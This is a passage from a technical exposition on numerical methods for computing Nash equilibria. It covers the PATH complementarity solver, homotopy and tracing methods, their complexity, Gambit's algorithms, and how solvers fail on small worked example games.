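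If the merit function has not fallen enough over the last 100 iterations, PATH starts again with different settings. Ferris and Munson (1998), in *Complementarity Problems in GAMS and the PATH Solver*, list three sets:

| Restart | Crash phase | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Reference multiple of 2, perturbation of 1 per cent of the initial error |
| 2 | Off | No initial perturbation |
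| 3 | On, with more patience | Reference multiple of 2, search along a straight line |

PATH's developers chose the restart settings and their order by testing on real models. Every restart begins from the same point, so a user who wants a different equilibrium has to supply a different starting point.

PATH also simplifies the problem before solving it. Its preprocessor removes variables whose values follow from simple linear conditions and restores them at the end. For one model in the manual, it found 112 conditions of one simple type and reduced the problem to 72 variables.

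PATH reports a solution when the error is at most 10⁻⁶, and it stops after 500 major iterations if it has not found one. By default, the limit on pivots in each major iteration is twice the number of variables. A 20×20 game has 42 variables, so the limit is 84 pivots. Lemke–Howson needs far more than that on the hard game of that size, although the two methods follow different paths.

### What the convergence theorems require

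Dirkse proved that the original algorithm converges to a solution from any starting point whose error is at most some fixed level, and that convergence is eventually faster than linear. The main condition is that, throughout the region of points within this error level and somewhat beyond it, the linearised normal map has a local inverse that magnifies changes by at most a fixed factor.

General-sum games can violate this condition, and the restaurant game does. When the starting point is the coin tosses with u = v = 1, the starting error is about 0.71. The point with x₁ = 2/3, y = (1/2, 1/2), u = 1, v = 1/3 and the coordinate of s for Alice's Thai equal to −1/2 has a smaller error, 0.58, so it belongs to the region. At that point Alice uses one strategy and Bob uses two, so the matrix is singular and there is no local inverse. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when starting from the coin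 tosses, although the basic path from there leads to an equilibrium.

The theorem of Ferris and colleagues for their 1998 framework needs much weaker assumptions. It only requires F to be continuously differentiable on and around the set allowed by the bounds. Any point on which the iterates accumulate is then a stationary point of Ψ, meaning that no small move within the bounds lowers Ψ to first order. Such a point may be a solution, or the solver may be stuck there without having found one.

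They also give two conditions under which a stationary point must be a solution:

- The block of the Jacobian for the free variables is invertible.
- After these variables are eliminated, the remaining matrix has no negative principal minor. (A principal minor is the determinant that remains after deleting some rows and the matching columns.)

No game in the MCP form meets the first condition, not even a zero-sum game, because the block for u and v is zero.

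The shorter complementarity problem has no free variables, but it fails the second condition if some cell has a positive payoff for both players. The principal minor for xᵢ′ and yⱼ′ is −aᵢⱼbᵢⱼ, where aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ are the two players' payoffs in cell (i, j). In the restaurant game, this minor is −2 for the cell where both choose Italian. These theorems therefore do not rule out PATH getting stuck on a game.

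The theory is more useful near a solution. Ferris and colleagues show that if the iterates accumulate at a strongly regular solution, the whole sequence converges to it faster than linearly. For a game, strong regularity requires the matrix for the strategies in use and the players' values to be invertible. After these variables are eliminated, the matrix for any unused best responses must also have only positive principal minors.

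Every equilibrium of a nondegenerate two-player game is strongly regular, but an equilibrium of a degenerate game may not be. For example, in the degenerate game with A = B = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], at the equilibrium where both players choose their second option, the remaining matrix is [[0, −1], [−1, 0]]. Its determinant is −1, so this equilibrium is not strongly regular. This has little effect on PATH in two-player games, because F is linear and PATH does not rely on fast convergence there. With three or more players, a degenerate equilibrium can slow the last iterations.

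### Who built PATH and how to use it

Ferris and Munson (1998) credit Ralph with the initial ideas and the convergence proof, and Dirkse with the first program. Rutherford wrote the code that connected solvers like PATH to GAMS, which brought PATH to economists. The normal map, the path and the watchdog steps date from this early work. Version 4.0, from September 1998, added the Fischer–Burmeister merit function and the gradient steps, and Kanzow is listed as one of its authors.

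Users can call PATH from the modelling languages GAMS and AMPL. The free online NEOS Server also accepts models for PATH in either language. For the programming language Julia, JuMP provides an unofficial package, PATHSolver.jl. The package's interface to the JuMP modelling language handles only linear complementarity problems, which is enough for two-player games. For games with more players, the user has to write functions that compute F and its Jacobian.

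PATH is closed-source. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The PATH Solver*, the free download is limited to 300 variables and 2,000 non-zero matrix entries. For games with full payoff tables, the non-zero limit is the tighter one. An n×n game has 2n² + 4n non-zero entries, so the largest square game within the limit is 30×30. The university also publishes a free licence key that removes both limits until 31 December 2035.

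*COMPASS* (Schmelzer, 2012) presents an open-source version of PATH for MATLAB and Octave that follows the same algorithm and was written to explain PATH rather than to compete with it. Kim extended PATH to models in which equations define some variables in terms of the others. The extension recomputes those variables at each major iteration. Kim's solver Selkie splits an equilibrium problem into groups of players and solves the groups separately, in parallel where possible, repeating until their answers agree.

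Interior-point methods move through the inside of the feasible set instead of pivoting along its edges. Schmelzer notes that they solve linear complementarity problems in polynomial time, whereas pivoting can take exponentially many steps. This is an advantage for monotone problems such as zero-sum games, but the same guarantee for general-sum games would give a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem. Schmelzer still used pivoting in COMPASS because the points along an unfinished path can serve as the next iterate.

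## Homotopy methods

PATH follows a new path in each Newton step, whereas a homotopy method follows a single path from a game with an obvious equilibrium to the game that needs solving. For almost every game, theorems guarantee that this path reaches an equilibrium, but no theorem guarantees that PATH will find one in general-sum games. The homotopy path can, however, be extremely long.

### Following a curve of solutions

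A homotopy is a continuous function H(z, t), where z is the vector of unknowns and t runs from 0 to 1. The equations H(z, 0) = 0 have a known solution, and H(z, 1) = 0 is the original problem. There are as many equations as entries in z, and t adds one more unknown, so the solutions normally form curves.

The homotopy H(z, t) = z³ − 3z + 4 − 8t has one real zero at t = 0, z ≈ −2.20, and one at t = 1, z ≈ 2.20. Along the curve of zeros connecting them, t rises to 0.75 at z = −1, falls to 0.25 at z = 1, and then rises to 1. A program that raised t in small steps and solved for z each time would lose the curve at t = 0.75, because just past that value the only real zero is near z = 2.

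Path-following programs therefore treat t as one more unknown and measure progress by arc length, the distance travelled along the curve. Each step has two parts:

- The predictor finds the tangent, the direction in which H does not change to first order, and moves a short distance along it.
- The corrector uses Newton's method to return to the curve, moving at right angles to the tangent.

From (z, t) = (−2.20, 0), a predictor step of length 0.5 gives (−1.91, 0.41), where H = −0.52. One correction gives (−1.87, 0.38), where H = −0.01. At a turning point, the derivative of H with respect to z is singular, which would stop an ordinary Newton method, but the derivatives with respect to z and t together still determine the tangent.

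### When the path must arrive

Herings and Peeters (2006), in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory*, trace the guarantee to a theorem that Browder proved in 1960. If a continuous family of functions, indexed by t from 0 to 1, maps a closed, bounded, convex set into itself, then a connected set of fixed points joins t = 0 to t = 1. This set may branch or have an awkward shape, but a program needs a simple curve to follow.

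The homotopy H(z, t, a) also depends on a starting choice a, such as the initial strategies. If the derivatives of H in z, t and a together have full rank at every zero, then for almost every a the zeros form smooth curves that never branch or stop between t = 0 and t = 1. Suppose also that there is only one zero at t = 0, that the derivative in z is invertible there, and that the curves stay in a bounded region. Then the curve from that zero must reach t = 1, because it cannot return to t = 0 or run off to infinity.

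Games easily meet the last requirement because probabilities are bounded. A game's equations have kinks where a strategy enters or leaves a support, but the argument still holds as long as only one strategy changes at a time.

### Tracing the logit equilibrium

In 1995 McKelvey and Palfrey introduced an equilibrium for players who make mistakes. Each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of every strategy and picks the strategy with the largest total. If the errors follow a particular distribution, the extreme value distribution, the row player chooses row i with probability

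xᵢ = exp(λ(Ay)ᵢ) / (exp(λ(Ay)₁) + … + exp(λ(Ay)ₘ)).

The column player's formula is the same with Bᵀx in place of Ay. A logit equilibrium satisfies both formulas. The number λ ≥ 0 is the precision. At λ = 0 each player plays all their strategies with equal probability, so the starting point is unique. As λ → ∞ the errors lose their influence, and any limit of logit equilibria is a Nash equilibrium. For almost every game, a single curve leads from uniform play to one Nash equilibrium. Setting t = λ/(1 + λ) puts the curve between t = 0 and t = 1.

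The restaurant game is an exception. Swapping both the players and the foods leaves the game and uniform play unchanged. The curve stays symmetric until λ ≈ 1.37, where Alice chooses Italian with probability 0.58. There it forks into three branches, one for each equilibrium, and the symmetric branch leads to the mixed one. Logit tracing always starts from uniform play, so the fork cannot be avoided by choosing a different starting point.

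Raising Alice's payoff for eating Italian together from 2 to 3 removes the symmetry:

| Precision λ | Alice's probability of Italian | Bob's probability of Italian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Bob leans towards Thai at first, but he leans towards Italian too once Alice's probability of Italian passes 2/3, at λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The path ends with both choosing Italian. At λ = 2 the formulas have two more solutions, near (0.16, 0.05) and (0.47, 0.24). They lie on another curve, which joins the Thai equilibrium to the mixed one and never meets the path.

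Turocy developed numerical methods for tracing these curves. In *A Dynamic Homotopy Interpretation of Quantal Response Equilibrium Correspondences*, he also proves that in 2×2 games, under a monotonicity condition, the curve from uniform play leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. When a game has two pure equilibria, the risk-dominant one has the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone. In the changed game the products are 3 × 1 = 3 for Italian and 1 × 2 = 2 for Thai. In the original game both products are 2.

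This result cannot hold for every choice of payoff units. Multiplying Bob's payoffs by ten doesn't change the equilibria or the comparison of the products, but it makes Bob react much more sharply than Alice. He settles on Thai while she is still undecided, she follows, and the curve ends with both choosing Thai. Herings and Peeters count this dependence on units as a drawback of using the logit path to choose among equilibria.

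The λ needed for a given precision depends on the equilibrium. Logit probabilities maximise the expected payoff plus 1/λ times the entropy of the strategy, a measure of randomness that lies between 0 and ln n for n strategies. A player's regret is therefore at most (ln n)/λ. As λ grows, regret falls much faster near a pure equilibrium than near a mixed one. In the changed restaurant game, which has a pure equilibrium, λ = 14 already brings regret below 10⁻⁶. Herings and Peeters illustrate their survey with a game with A = [[2, 1], [1, 4]] and B = [[2, 4], [4, 0]], whose only equilibrium is x = (2/3, 1/3), y = (3/4, 1/4). For large λ the column player's regret there is about 0.275/λ, so a regret of 10⁻⁶ needs a λ of about 275,000. Programs reach such large values by taking longer steps as the curve straightens.

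### The global Newton method

Govindan and Wilson's global Newton method changes the payoffs instead of introducing mistakes. It adds a bonus to the payoffs of certain strategies, regardless of what the opponents do, and then removes it. If the bonuses are large enough and each player has a single strategy with the largest bonus, the only equilibrium is for each player to play their own largest-bonus strategy.

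The method relies on a structure theorem that Kohlberg and Mertens proved in 1986. For fixed numbers of players and strategies, the pairs of a game and one of its equilibria form a surface above the space of games. This surface is folded, with one layer above some games and three or more above others, but by the theorem it can be flattened onto the space of games without tearing.

For games that differ only in their bonuses, the proof is short. Given the bonuses and an equilibrium, assign each strategy the number

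z = its probability + its payoff, including the bonus.

Conversely, every list of numbers z, one per strategy, corresponds to exactly one set of bonuses and one equilibrium of the game with those bonuses. For each player, there is exactly one value u for which the amounts by which the z's exceed u add up to 1. These amounts are the strategies' probabilities, and u is the player's equilibrium payoff. A strategy with z below u has probability zero, and its payoff including the bonus is z. Each strategy's bonus is z minus its probability and its ordinary payoff. As in PATH's normal map, a single number records both a strategy's probability and its loss.

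The method fixes a list of bonuses g, multiplies it by a number τ, and follows the curve of equilibria as τ changes. Let D be the matrix of derivatives of the bonuses with respect to z. An ordinary Newton step would use the inverse of D, which does not exist at a fold. The global version moves z in the direction −det(D)·D⁻¹g, which remains defined at a fold, and changes τ at the rate −det(D), so τ reverses direction when the determinant changes sign.

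In the restaurant game, take the bonuses from the earlier pivoting example, τ for Alice's Italian and 2τ for Bob's Thai. The path begins as it did there, but it can continue past the first equilibrium:

| Bonus τ | Play | Equilibrium at τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to 1 | Alice Italian, Bob Thai | |
| Stays at 1 | Alice switches to Thai | |
| Falls from 1 to −1 | Both Thai | Both Thai |
| Stays at −1 | Bob's probability of Italian rises from 0 to 2/3 | |
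| Rises from −1 to 1/2 | Both mix | Mixed |
| Stays at 1/2 | Bob's probability of Italian rises from 1/6 to 1 | |
| Falls from 1/2 to −2 | Both Italian | Both Italian |

At τ = −2 Alice switches to Thai, and τ then decreases without bound. If one equilibrium is enough, the program can stop at the first crossing of τ = 0. If it continues, with negative bonuses acting as penalties, it finds all three equilibria in this game. In some other games, there are equilibria on closed loops that the path never reaches.

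The curve consists of straight pieces when there are two players, but with more players the pieces are curved and the program needs correctors. Govindan and Wilson also devised a faster variant, iterated polymatrix approximation. At each step it replaces the game with a nearby polymatrix game, in which each player's payoff is the sum of payoffs from two-player games with the others, so that linear pivoting works.

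### Lemke–Howson as a single bonus

If only one strategy receives a bonus, the path is the one that the Lemke–Howson algorithm follows when it drops that strategy's label. Herings and Peeters credit this observation to Wilson. For example, in the 3×2 game used above to illustrate the pivots, with A = [[3, 3], [2, 5], [0, 6]] and B = [[3, 2], [2, 4], [3, 0]], a large bonus on row 2 makes the row player choose row 2, and the column player answers with column 2.

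1. When the bonus has fallen to 1, rows 2 and 3 both earn 6. The probability of row 3 rises to 2/5, where the two columns become equally good.
2. The probability of column 1 then rises from 0 to 1/3 while the bonus falls from 1 to 0. This is the equilibrium that the pivots reached.

The bonus falls steadily in this game, but in others it has to rise again on the way.

### The linear tracing procedure

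Harsanyi's linear tracing procedure of 1975 became the core of the theory of equilibrium selection that he and Selten published in 1988. It starts from a prior, a guess at each player's mixed strategy. At stage t, a player's payoff is t times the payoff against the others' actual strategies plus (1 − t) times the payoff against the prior. At t = 0 everyone plays a best response to the prior, and at t = 1 everyone plays the original game.

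Suppose the prior in the restaurant game is that Alice chooses Italian with probability 0.5 and Bob chooses it with probability 0.6. Alice starts with Italian and Bob with Thai. As t rises, each puts more weight on what the other is doing. Alice would switch at t = 4/9, but Bob would switch at t = 1/3. Bob therefore moves to Italian while t stays at 1/3, and both then choose Italian until t = 1. If the prior probability that Bob chooses Italian is 0.4 instead, Alice switches at t = 1/6, and the path ends with both choosing Thai. If it is 0.5, both would switch at t = 1/3, and the path is no longer unique. Herings and Peeters explain that for almost every pair of a game and a prior, such ties do not occur and there is a single path from t = 0 to t = 1.

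The path can also end in a mixed equilibrium. In Herings and Peeters' example game, with a uniform prior, the players choose row 2 and column 1 until t = 1/2. The probability of row 1 then rises to 5/6 while t stays at 1/2. From there both players mix, and their probabilities move gradually to (2/3, 1/3) and (3/4, 1/4).

For two players, van den Elzen and Talman's algorithm follows this path exactly by pivoting. At stage t, each player must choose a mixture of the prior, with weight 1 − t, and any mixed strategy, with weight t. The conditions are linear, so each pivot covers one straight piece of the path. For more players, Herings and van den Elzen divide the space of strategies and t into small simplices and approximate the path with a piecewise linear one that ends at an ε-Nash equilibrium.

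In *A differentiable homotopy to compute Nash equilibria of n-person games*, Herings and Peeters (2001) remove the kinks instead. They give each strategy one variable α. Its probability is α² if α is positive and zero otherwise, and its slack is α² if α is negative and zero otherwise. One of the two is therefore zero, so complementarity holds automatically. The remaining equations require that payoff plus slack equal the player's value and that each player's probabilities add up to 1. Because the squares are smooth at zero, standard predictor–corrector software can follow the whole path without special handling for changes in the support.

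The form of the deformation can matter as much as the starting point. *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality* (2025) follows two smooth paths that start at the same point for the same game tree but end at different equilibria. *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (2026) uses a logarithmic barrier, a term that penalizes very small probabilities, to keep the probability of every strategy positive until the path ends.

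### The index and the equilibria a path can reach

The sign of det(D) at an equilibrium is the equilibrium's index, the same +1 or −1 that Shapley assigned to the ends of Lemke–Howson paths. In the restaurant game, the determinant is 1 at a pure equilibrium and −9/4 at the mixed one.

The index determines whether τ is falling or rising when the curve passes through the equilibrium. A path that starts from a single equilibrium at large τ reaches τ = 0 with τ falling, so the first equilibrium it reaches has index +1. If the path returns to τ = 0, the next equilibrium has index −1, and the signs keep alternating. The last one has index +1 because τ then falls without limit. Closed loops cross τ = 0 equally often in each direction, so the indices of all equilibria in a nondegenerate game add up to +1.

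The same argument applies to the logit path and linear tracing, since both start from a single solution. Without a tie or a fork, neither can end at the mixed equilibrium of the restaurant game. However, the index does not distinguish pure from mixed equilibria. In the 3×3 coordination game, the pure equilibria have index +1, the three equilibria that mix two strategies have −1, and the one that mixes all three has +1.

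An equilibrium with index +1 may still be unreachable by a given method, as Wilson's example shows for Lemke–Howson. Linear tracing can always reach a strict equilibrium, because if that equilibrium is the prior, it remains an equilibrium at every t. An equilibrium is strict if any deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff. Starting from the equilibrium helps confirm a guess but doesn't help come up with one.

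### How PATH's path differs

With three or more players, PATH follows each path only to solve a linear approximation of the game. It can leave a path early because the next major iteration starts a new one from that point. A homotopy program has to stay close to a single curve, because a predictor step that is too long can land on a neighbouring curve, which may lead back to t = 0 or be a closed loop.

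With two players the approximation is exact, so PATH's path runs through the whole problem. The starting error acts as payoff bonuses that shrink in proportion to 1 − t. If Alice and Bob start with coin tosses and u = v = 1, these bonuses are 1/2 for Alice's Thai and 1/2 for Bob's Italian. The game with these bonuses has three equilibria, namely the coin tosses and the two pure ones. The coin tosses have index −1 in this game, which is why PATH can go straight to the original game's mixed equilibrium.

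This also explains why PATH has no comparable guarantee. Its starting game may have several equilibria, so a path can turn back and end at another of them. A path can also go to infinity because the variables u and v are unbounded.

### Why the end of the path is harder to find than an equilibrium

Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that computing the equilibrium at which a homotopy path ends is PSPACE-complete for linear tracing, even with two players and a starting game that gives each player a payoff of 1 for their first strategy and 0 for any other. They extended the result to the van den Elzen–Talman, Herings–van den Elzen and Herings–Peeters algorithms with a uniform prior, and to Lemke–Howson with any choice of first label. They suggest that the result is a general principle,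 but their theorems do not cover logit tracing or the global Newton method with a bonus for every player.

Finding *some* equilibrium of a two-player game is only PPAD-complete. This is consistent with the PSPACE-completeness result because the end of any line solves End-of-the-Line, whereas the PSPACE-complete version requires the end of the line that begins at the known start. An equilibrium is easy to check, but there is no known shortcut for verifying that it lies at the end of a given path, other than following the path. A polynomial-time algorithm for bimatrix games, if one were found, might return a different equilibrium from the one at the end of that path.

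Following a line is PSPACE-hard because a line can represent the run of a computer with limited memory. Each bit string describes a complete state of the computer. The successor circuit computes the next state and the predecessor circuit computes the previous one, so the computation must be able to run backwards. The end of the line is the computer's final state.

Goldberg and colleagues transfer this to homotopies through the coloured cube from the PPAD proof, in which tubes of colours 1, 2 and 3 represent lines and colour 0 fills the rest. Their starting function has no tubes inside the cube, and the final function has all of them. In cubelets with colour 0 in both, the two functions move points in the same direction, so no mixture of them has a fixed point there. The path of fixed points must therefore follow the tube that begins at the known start to its end. The construction needs three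 dimensions because the crossings in the two-dimensional version keep the set of endpoints but change which start leads to which end.

Lemke–Howson posed an extra difficulty because, in a game with n strategies per player, the algorithm can start by dropping any of 2n labels. Goldberg and colleagues therefore put two copies of the hard game inside a larger one. At least one copy does not contain the subsidised strategy, and the equilibrium in that copy encodes the answer.

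The same construction can force t to turn back exponentially many times. Multiplying the final function's movements by 10 in one thin layer of the cube restricts fixed points on the path there to t of at most 1/4. Dividing them by 10 in another restricts fixed points there to t of at least 3/4. Every edge of the line passes through both layers, so t must move repeatedly between these two ranges.

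These results concern the worst case, and many paths are short. They are a more serious problem for Harsanyi and Selten's theory, which treats the end of the tracing path as the outcome rational players should expect. No known method can compute that outcome in reasonable time for the hardest games.

### What Gambit offers

Gambit is a free library of software for finite games. Gambit's *Equilibrium computation* lists eleven methods, six of which follow paths or use pivots:

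| Gambit's name | Method | Players |
|---|---|---|
| lcp | Lemke–Howson, restarted from the equilibria it finds | 2 |
| logit | Logit tracing | Any number |
| gnm | Global Newton method | Any number |
| ipa | Iterated polymatrix approximation | Any number |
| hp | Linear tracing with the Herings–Peeters homotopy | Any number |
| simpdiv | Path-following on finer and finer grids | Any number |

The other five methods are a linear program for constant-sum games, a search for pure equilibria, complete enumeration for two-player games, support enumeration with polynomial equations, and descent on a function that is zero exactly at the equilibria. The Herings–Peeters method is the newest, added in version 17.0.0-beta.1 of 8 September 2026, according to the changelog on Gambit's *Install* page. When the logit or Herings–Peeters path forks, as the logit path does in the restaurant game, Gambit perturbs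 the path and continues.

For gnm and ipa, the user supplies a mixed-strategy profile that sets the direction of the bonuses and must give each player a single most likely strategy. For hp, the profile is the prior, and each player must have a single best response to it. These conditions ensure that the path has a unique starting point.

Gambit's documentation describes logit and gnm (the global Newton method) as globally convergent, meaning that they eventually reduce regret to any required level. Ganzfried classes gnm as a heuristic without a guarantee. The theorem covers the exact curve for almost every direction of bonuses, but a program follows the curve in finite steps and can leave it.

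Logit tracing was the only Gambit method to solve a reduced three-player poker game in Ganzfried's tests. However, *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) found that the method struggled to reach the required accuracy on several game trees.

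## How complementarity solvers fail on games

PATH can stop far from any equilibrium or at a point that only looks like one. Most of these failures have examples small enough to work through by hand, and most leave some sign in the solver's log.

### Low points that are not solutions

A merit function is zero only at a solution, but it can have low points elsewhere. Take the one-variable problem

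0 ≤ x ⊥ (x − 1)² − 1.01 ≥ 0.

At x = 0 the function equals −0.01, so x = 0 is not a solution. The only solution is 1 + √1.01, about 2.005. Measure the error by the size of min(x, F(x)), which is zero exactly at a solution:

| x | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 2.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

A solver that starts at x = 0 and accepts only small steps that reduce the error cannot leave that point. The error is also the same at x = 0 as at x = 2, even though x = 2 is close to the solution, so the error does not measure distance to the solution.

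*Hard nonlinear complementarity problem with Billup's function* (Romero Aguilar, 2022) reverses the signs of the function in "billups", a problem from the MCPLIB test collection. Two variants of Newton's method started at x = 0 and ended there with an error of 0.01, although the accompanying text says one of them should succeed.

PATH's two main tools also fail at x = 0. The linearised problem, 0 ≤ x ⊥ −0.01 − 2x ≥ 0, has no solution. A gradient step would lower the merit function only by making x negative, which violates the bound x ≥ 0.

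A solver can escape by adding a proximal term, which penalises distance from the current point x̄. *Improving the robustness of descent-based methods for semismooth equations using proximal perturbations* (2000) develops this into a strategy for leaving local minima in a controlled way. In this example, adding 2(x − x̄) to F makes each step x = √(0.01 + 2x̄). Starting from 0, the steps give 0.1, 0.46, 0.96, 1.39, 1.67 and so on, approaching 2.005.

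A homotopy also works, because the error does not have to fall along its path. The equation (1 − t)(x − 0.1) + tF(x) = 0 has the solution x = 0.1 at t = 0, x = 1.1 at t = 1/2 and x = 2.005 at t = 1. Along this curve the error rises from 0.2 to 1.01 before it falls to zero. Billups and Watson's *A Probability-One Homotopy Algorithm for Nonsmooth Equations and Mixed Complementarity Problems* lists "billups" among the problems its homotopy code solved that are generally regarded as very hard.

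In a two-player game F is linear, so the merit function matters only when the linear solver fails. With three players, the full trap can occur. Suppose three friends each decide whether to go out. Staying home has a payoff of 0. Going out has a payoff of 0.35 if the other two friends' choices match each other and −0.15 if they don't. If each of the others goes out with probability p, the expected payoff from going out is 0.1 + (p − 1/2)². This is always positive, so the only equilibrium in which all three use the same probability is p = 1.

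A solver that starts all three at p = 0.7 treats both options as in use, and so looks for a p at which going out pays exactly 0. There is none. Full Newton steps, with the value of each player set to 0, give:

| Major iteration | p | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.758 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The second step raises the error. PATH's acceptance rule, with a reference multiple of 20, allows this increase, and PATH reaches the equilibrium two steps later. A stricter solver might take only half of the second step, to p = 0.554, where the error is 0.103. From there, the path toward the next Newton point turns back before reaching it, and gradient steps lead to a point near p = 1/2 with an error of about 0.1.

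The solver gets trapped only if the players' probabilities move together. At probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5, the players' payoffs from going out are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.06, so the total error is lower than when all three probabilities are 0.5. Unequal starting probabilities therefore give the solver a way to reduce the error.

### Paths that turn back

The linear solver can fail even when the linear problem has an obvious solution. Suppose two firms choose between a new technical standard and an old one. A firm that adopts the new standard gets a payoff of 3 if the other firm adopts it too and 1 if not, while a firm that chooses the old one gets 0 either way. The new standard is better whatever the other firm does, so the only equilibrium is for both to adopt it.

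Start the first firm at probability 0.5 of adopting and the second at 0.4. Without its crash phase, PATH's basic path runs as follows:

1. As t rises from 0 to 4/9, both probabilities fall. The second firm's reaches 0 when the first firm's is 1/18.
2. The first firm's probability falls to 0 while t stays at 4/9.
3. Both firms keep the old standard, and t falls back to 0. If nothing stopped it, t would go on falling for ever, which makes this a ray.

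The starting error acts as a penalty on adopting the new standard, and this penalty makes the starting mix an equilibrium. As the penalty shrinks, each firm stays indifferent only if the other adopts less often, so the path moves away from the real game's equilibrium. More generally, no path can join the two, because the starting mix has index −1 in the game with penalties and the only equilibrium of the real game has index +1.

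The remedy is to start from a game with only one equilibrium. If both firms start on the old standard with payoff guesses u = 10 and v = 12, t rises to 0.9, falls to 0.75 and then rises to 1, where both firms adopt the new standard. Lemke's original start works on the same principle, and Ferris and Munson report that PATH switches to it if the linear solver fails in the first major iteration. When the solver ends on a ray, PATH returns a point a short distance along the ray instead of its base.

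PATH's log marks a ray with the code R. The same code appears whether a linear problem has no solution, as in the one-variable example, or has a solution that the path did not reach. The bounded formulation that Kim's PathAVI solves rules out the second case for two-player games.

### Ties and duplicated strategies

Modellers often duplicate strategies by accident, for example by listing two power-plant bids that always produce the same dispatch. If Alice's list contains "Italian" twice, then in the equilibrium where both players eat Italian, she can split her probability between the two entries in any way. The slack conditions of the two entries give identical rows in the matrix for the strategies in use, so the matrix is singular and there is no unique Newton step.

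PATH's proximal perturbation picks one of these equilibria. It treats the two entries alike, so it preserves the difference between their probabilities as long as both stay positive. If the starting point puts 0.2 and 0.5 on the duplicates and 0.3 on Thai, the solution puts 0.35 and 0.65 on the duplicates. This equilibrium is correct, but the split is an artifact of the starting point, so it is better to merge the duplicates.

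Ties that come from the payoffs are harder to spot. Suppose the friends' payoffs for going out change to 0.25 when the other two agree and −0.25 when they differ. If all three go out with probability p, the expected payoff from going out is (p − 1/2)², so all three tossing coins is an equilibrium. It is not isolated, because if two friends toss coins, the third can use any probability. Three lines of equilibria cross at this point, where the derivatives of all the payoff differences are zero.

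Newton's method now only halves the distance to the solution at each step, moving p from 0.7 to 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525. After eight steps p is 0.5008 and the error is 6 × 10⁻⁷, below PATH's tolerance. The payoffs match to six digits, but the strategies are right to only three. Ferris and Munson describe slow final convergence as a sign that the matrix may be singular at the solution.

A small change in the payoffs can eliminate such an equilibrium. Raising both payoffs for going out by 0.01 removes it, as in the earlier version of the game. Lowering both by 0.01 replaces it with two equilibria in which all three friends use the same probability, p = 0.4 in one and p = 0.6 in the other. The equilibrium is therefore unreliable when the payoffs are estimated from data.

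### Payoffs on the wrong scale

PATH's tolerance of 10⁻⁶ is absolute, so whether it accepts a point can depend on the units of the payoffs. If the restaurant payoffs are measured in millions of dollars, a payoff of 2 dollars becomes 0.000002. Suppose PATH starts where both players choose a restaurant by tossing a coin and u = v = 0.000001. The only errors are two slacks of 0.0000005, so PATH accepts the starting point as a solution, even though each player has a regret of $0.25 on payoffs of $1 or $2.

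Very large payoffs cause the opposite problem. Ferris and Munson describe "titan", a model whose starting Jacobian had rows with absolute entries summing to anywhere from 0.0028 to 9.5 million. PATH could not solve it until they rescaled two blocks of equations and two blocks of variables, which cut the ratio between the largest and smallest sums from about 3.4 billion to about 3,400.

The simplest remedy is to shift and rescale each player's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. This works badly if one payoff is far larger in magnitude than the rest. For example, a modeller might discourage one combination of moves with a payoff of −1,000,000 while all other payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After rescaling, a regret of 1 in the original units becomes about 10⁻⁶, the size of the tolerance. A penalty of −10 would normally discourage that combination just as well.

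With three or more players, each expected payoff is a sum of products of at least two probabilities, which causes further problems. GAMS's default starting values of 0 are harmless for two players, but here they make all payoffs and their derivatives zero. The first linearised problem then contains no information about the game, and every strategy profile solves it with values of 0. Iterates whose probabilities do not add up to 1 also distort the payoffs. If each player's probabilities add up to 2 in a six-player game, every expected payoff is 2⁵ = 32 times too large.

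High powers of the probabilities make the linearisation poor. In the path-clearing game with 20 neighbours, the equilibrium where all stay home with the same probability p requires p¹⁹ = 1/2, so p is about 0.964. The curve p¹⁹ is almost flat at p = 0.5, and Newton's method jumps from there to about 6,900. If the solver stops this jump at the upper bound of 1, the next steps give 0.974, 0.965 and 0.964. Without the bound, it would need over a hundred steps to return to the solution, since each step reduces p by only about a nineteenth.

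### An equilibrium, but which one?

Finding one equilibrium gives no information about the others, and determining whether others exist is NP-hard. Users therefore restart the solver from many points, but random starting points can all lead to the same equilibrium. In the restaurant game, for example, PATH's basic path would lead to the mixed equilibrium from all of a thousand random mixtures. A better sample also varies the starting supports and their sizes, as well as the starting values u and v.

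If each start leads to a particular equilibrium with probability s, then k independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. For s = 0.01, 100 starts all miss it 37 per cent of the time, and it takes 459 starts to bring that below 1 per cent. If the solver's path never reaches the equilibrium from any start, then s = 0 and adding more starts will not find it.

The index gives a partial check on whether a search has found every equilibrium, because the indices of all equilibria of a nondegenerate game add up to +1. If a search of the restaurant game has found only the two pure equilibria, the total is +2, so it has missed at least one equilibrium with index −1. A total of +1 doesn't show that the search is complete, since finding just one pure equilibrium also gives +1.

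A modeller who wants the equilibrium with, say, the highest total payoff can find it by complete enumeration in a two-player game of moderate size. For larger games, the modeller can usually report only the best equilibrium found.

### Small residual, large regret

A solver's residual combines errors in probabilities with errors in payoffs, but a player cares only about regret. To relate the two, suppose that the payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and that the row player's m probabilities xᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Let sᵢ be the slack of row i, and let ρ be the largest absolute value of min(xᵢ, sᵢ) over all rows.

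- No slack is below −ρ, so the best row earns at most u + ρ.
- A row with slack at most ρ earns at least u − ρ, so it falls short of the best row by at most 2ρ.
- A row with slack above ρ has probability at most ρ, and it falls short by at most 1.

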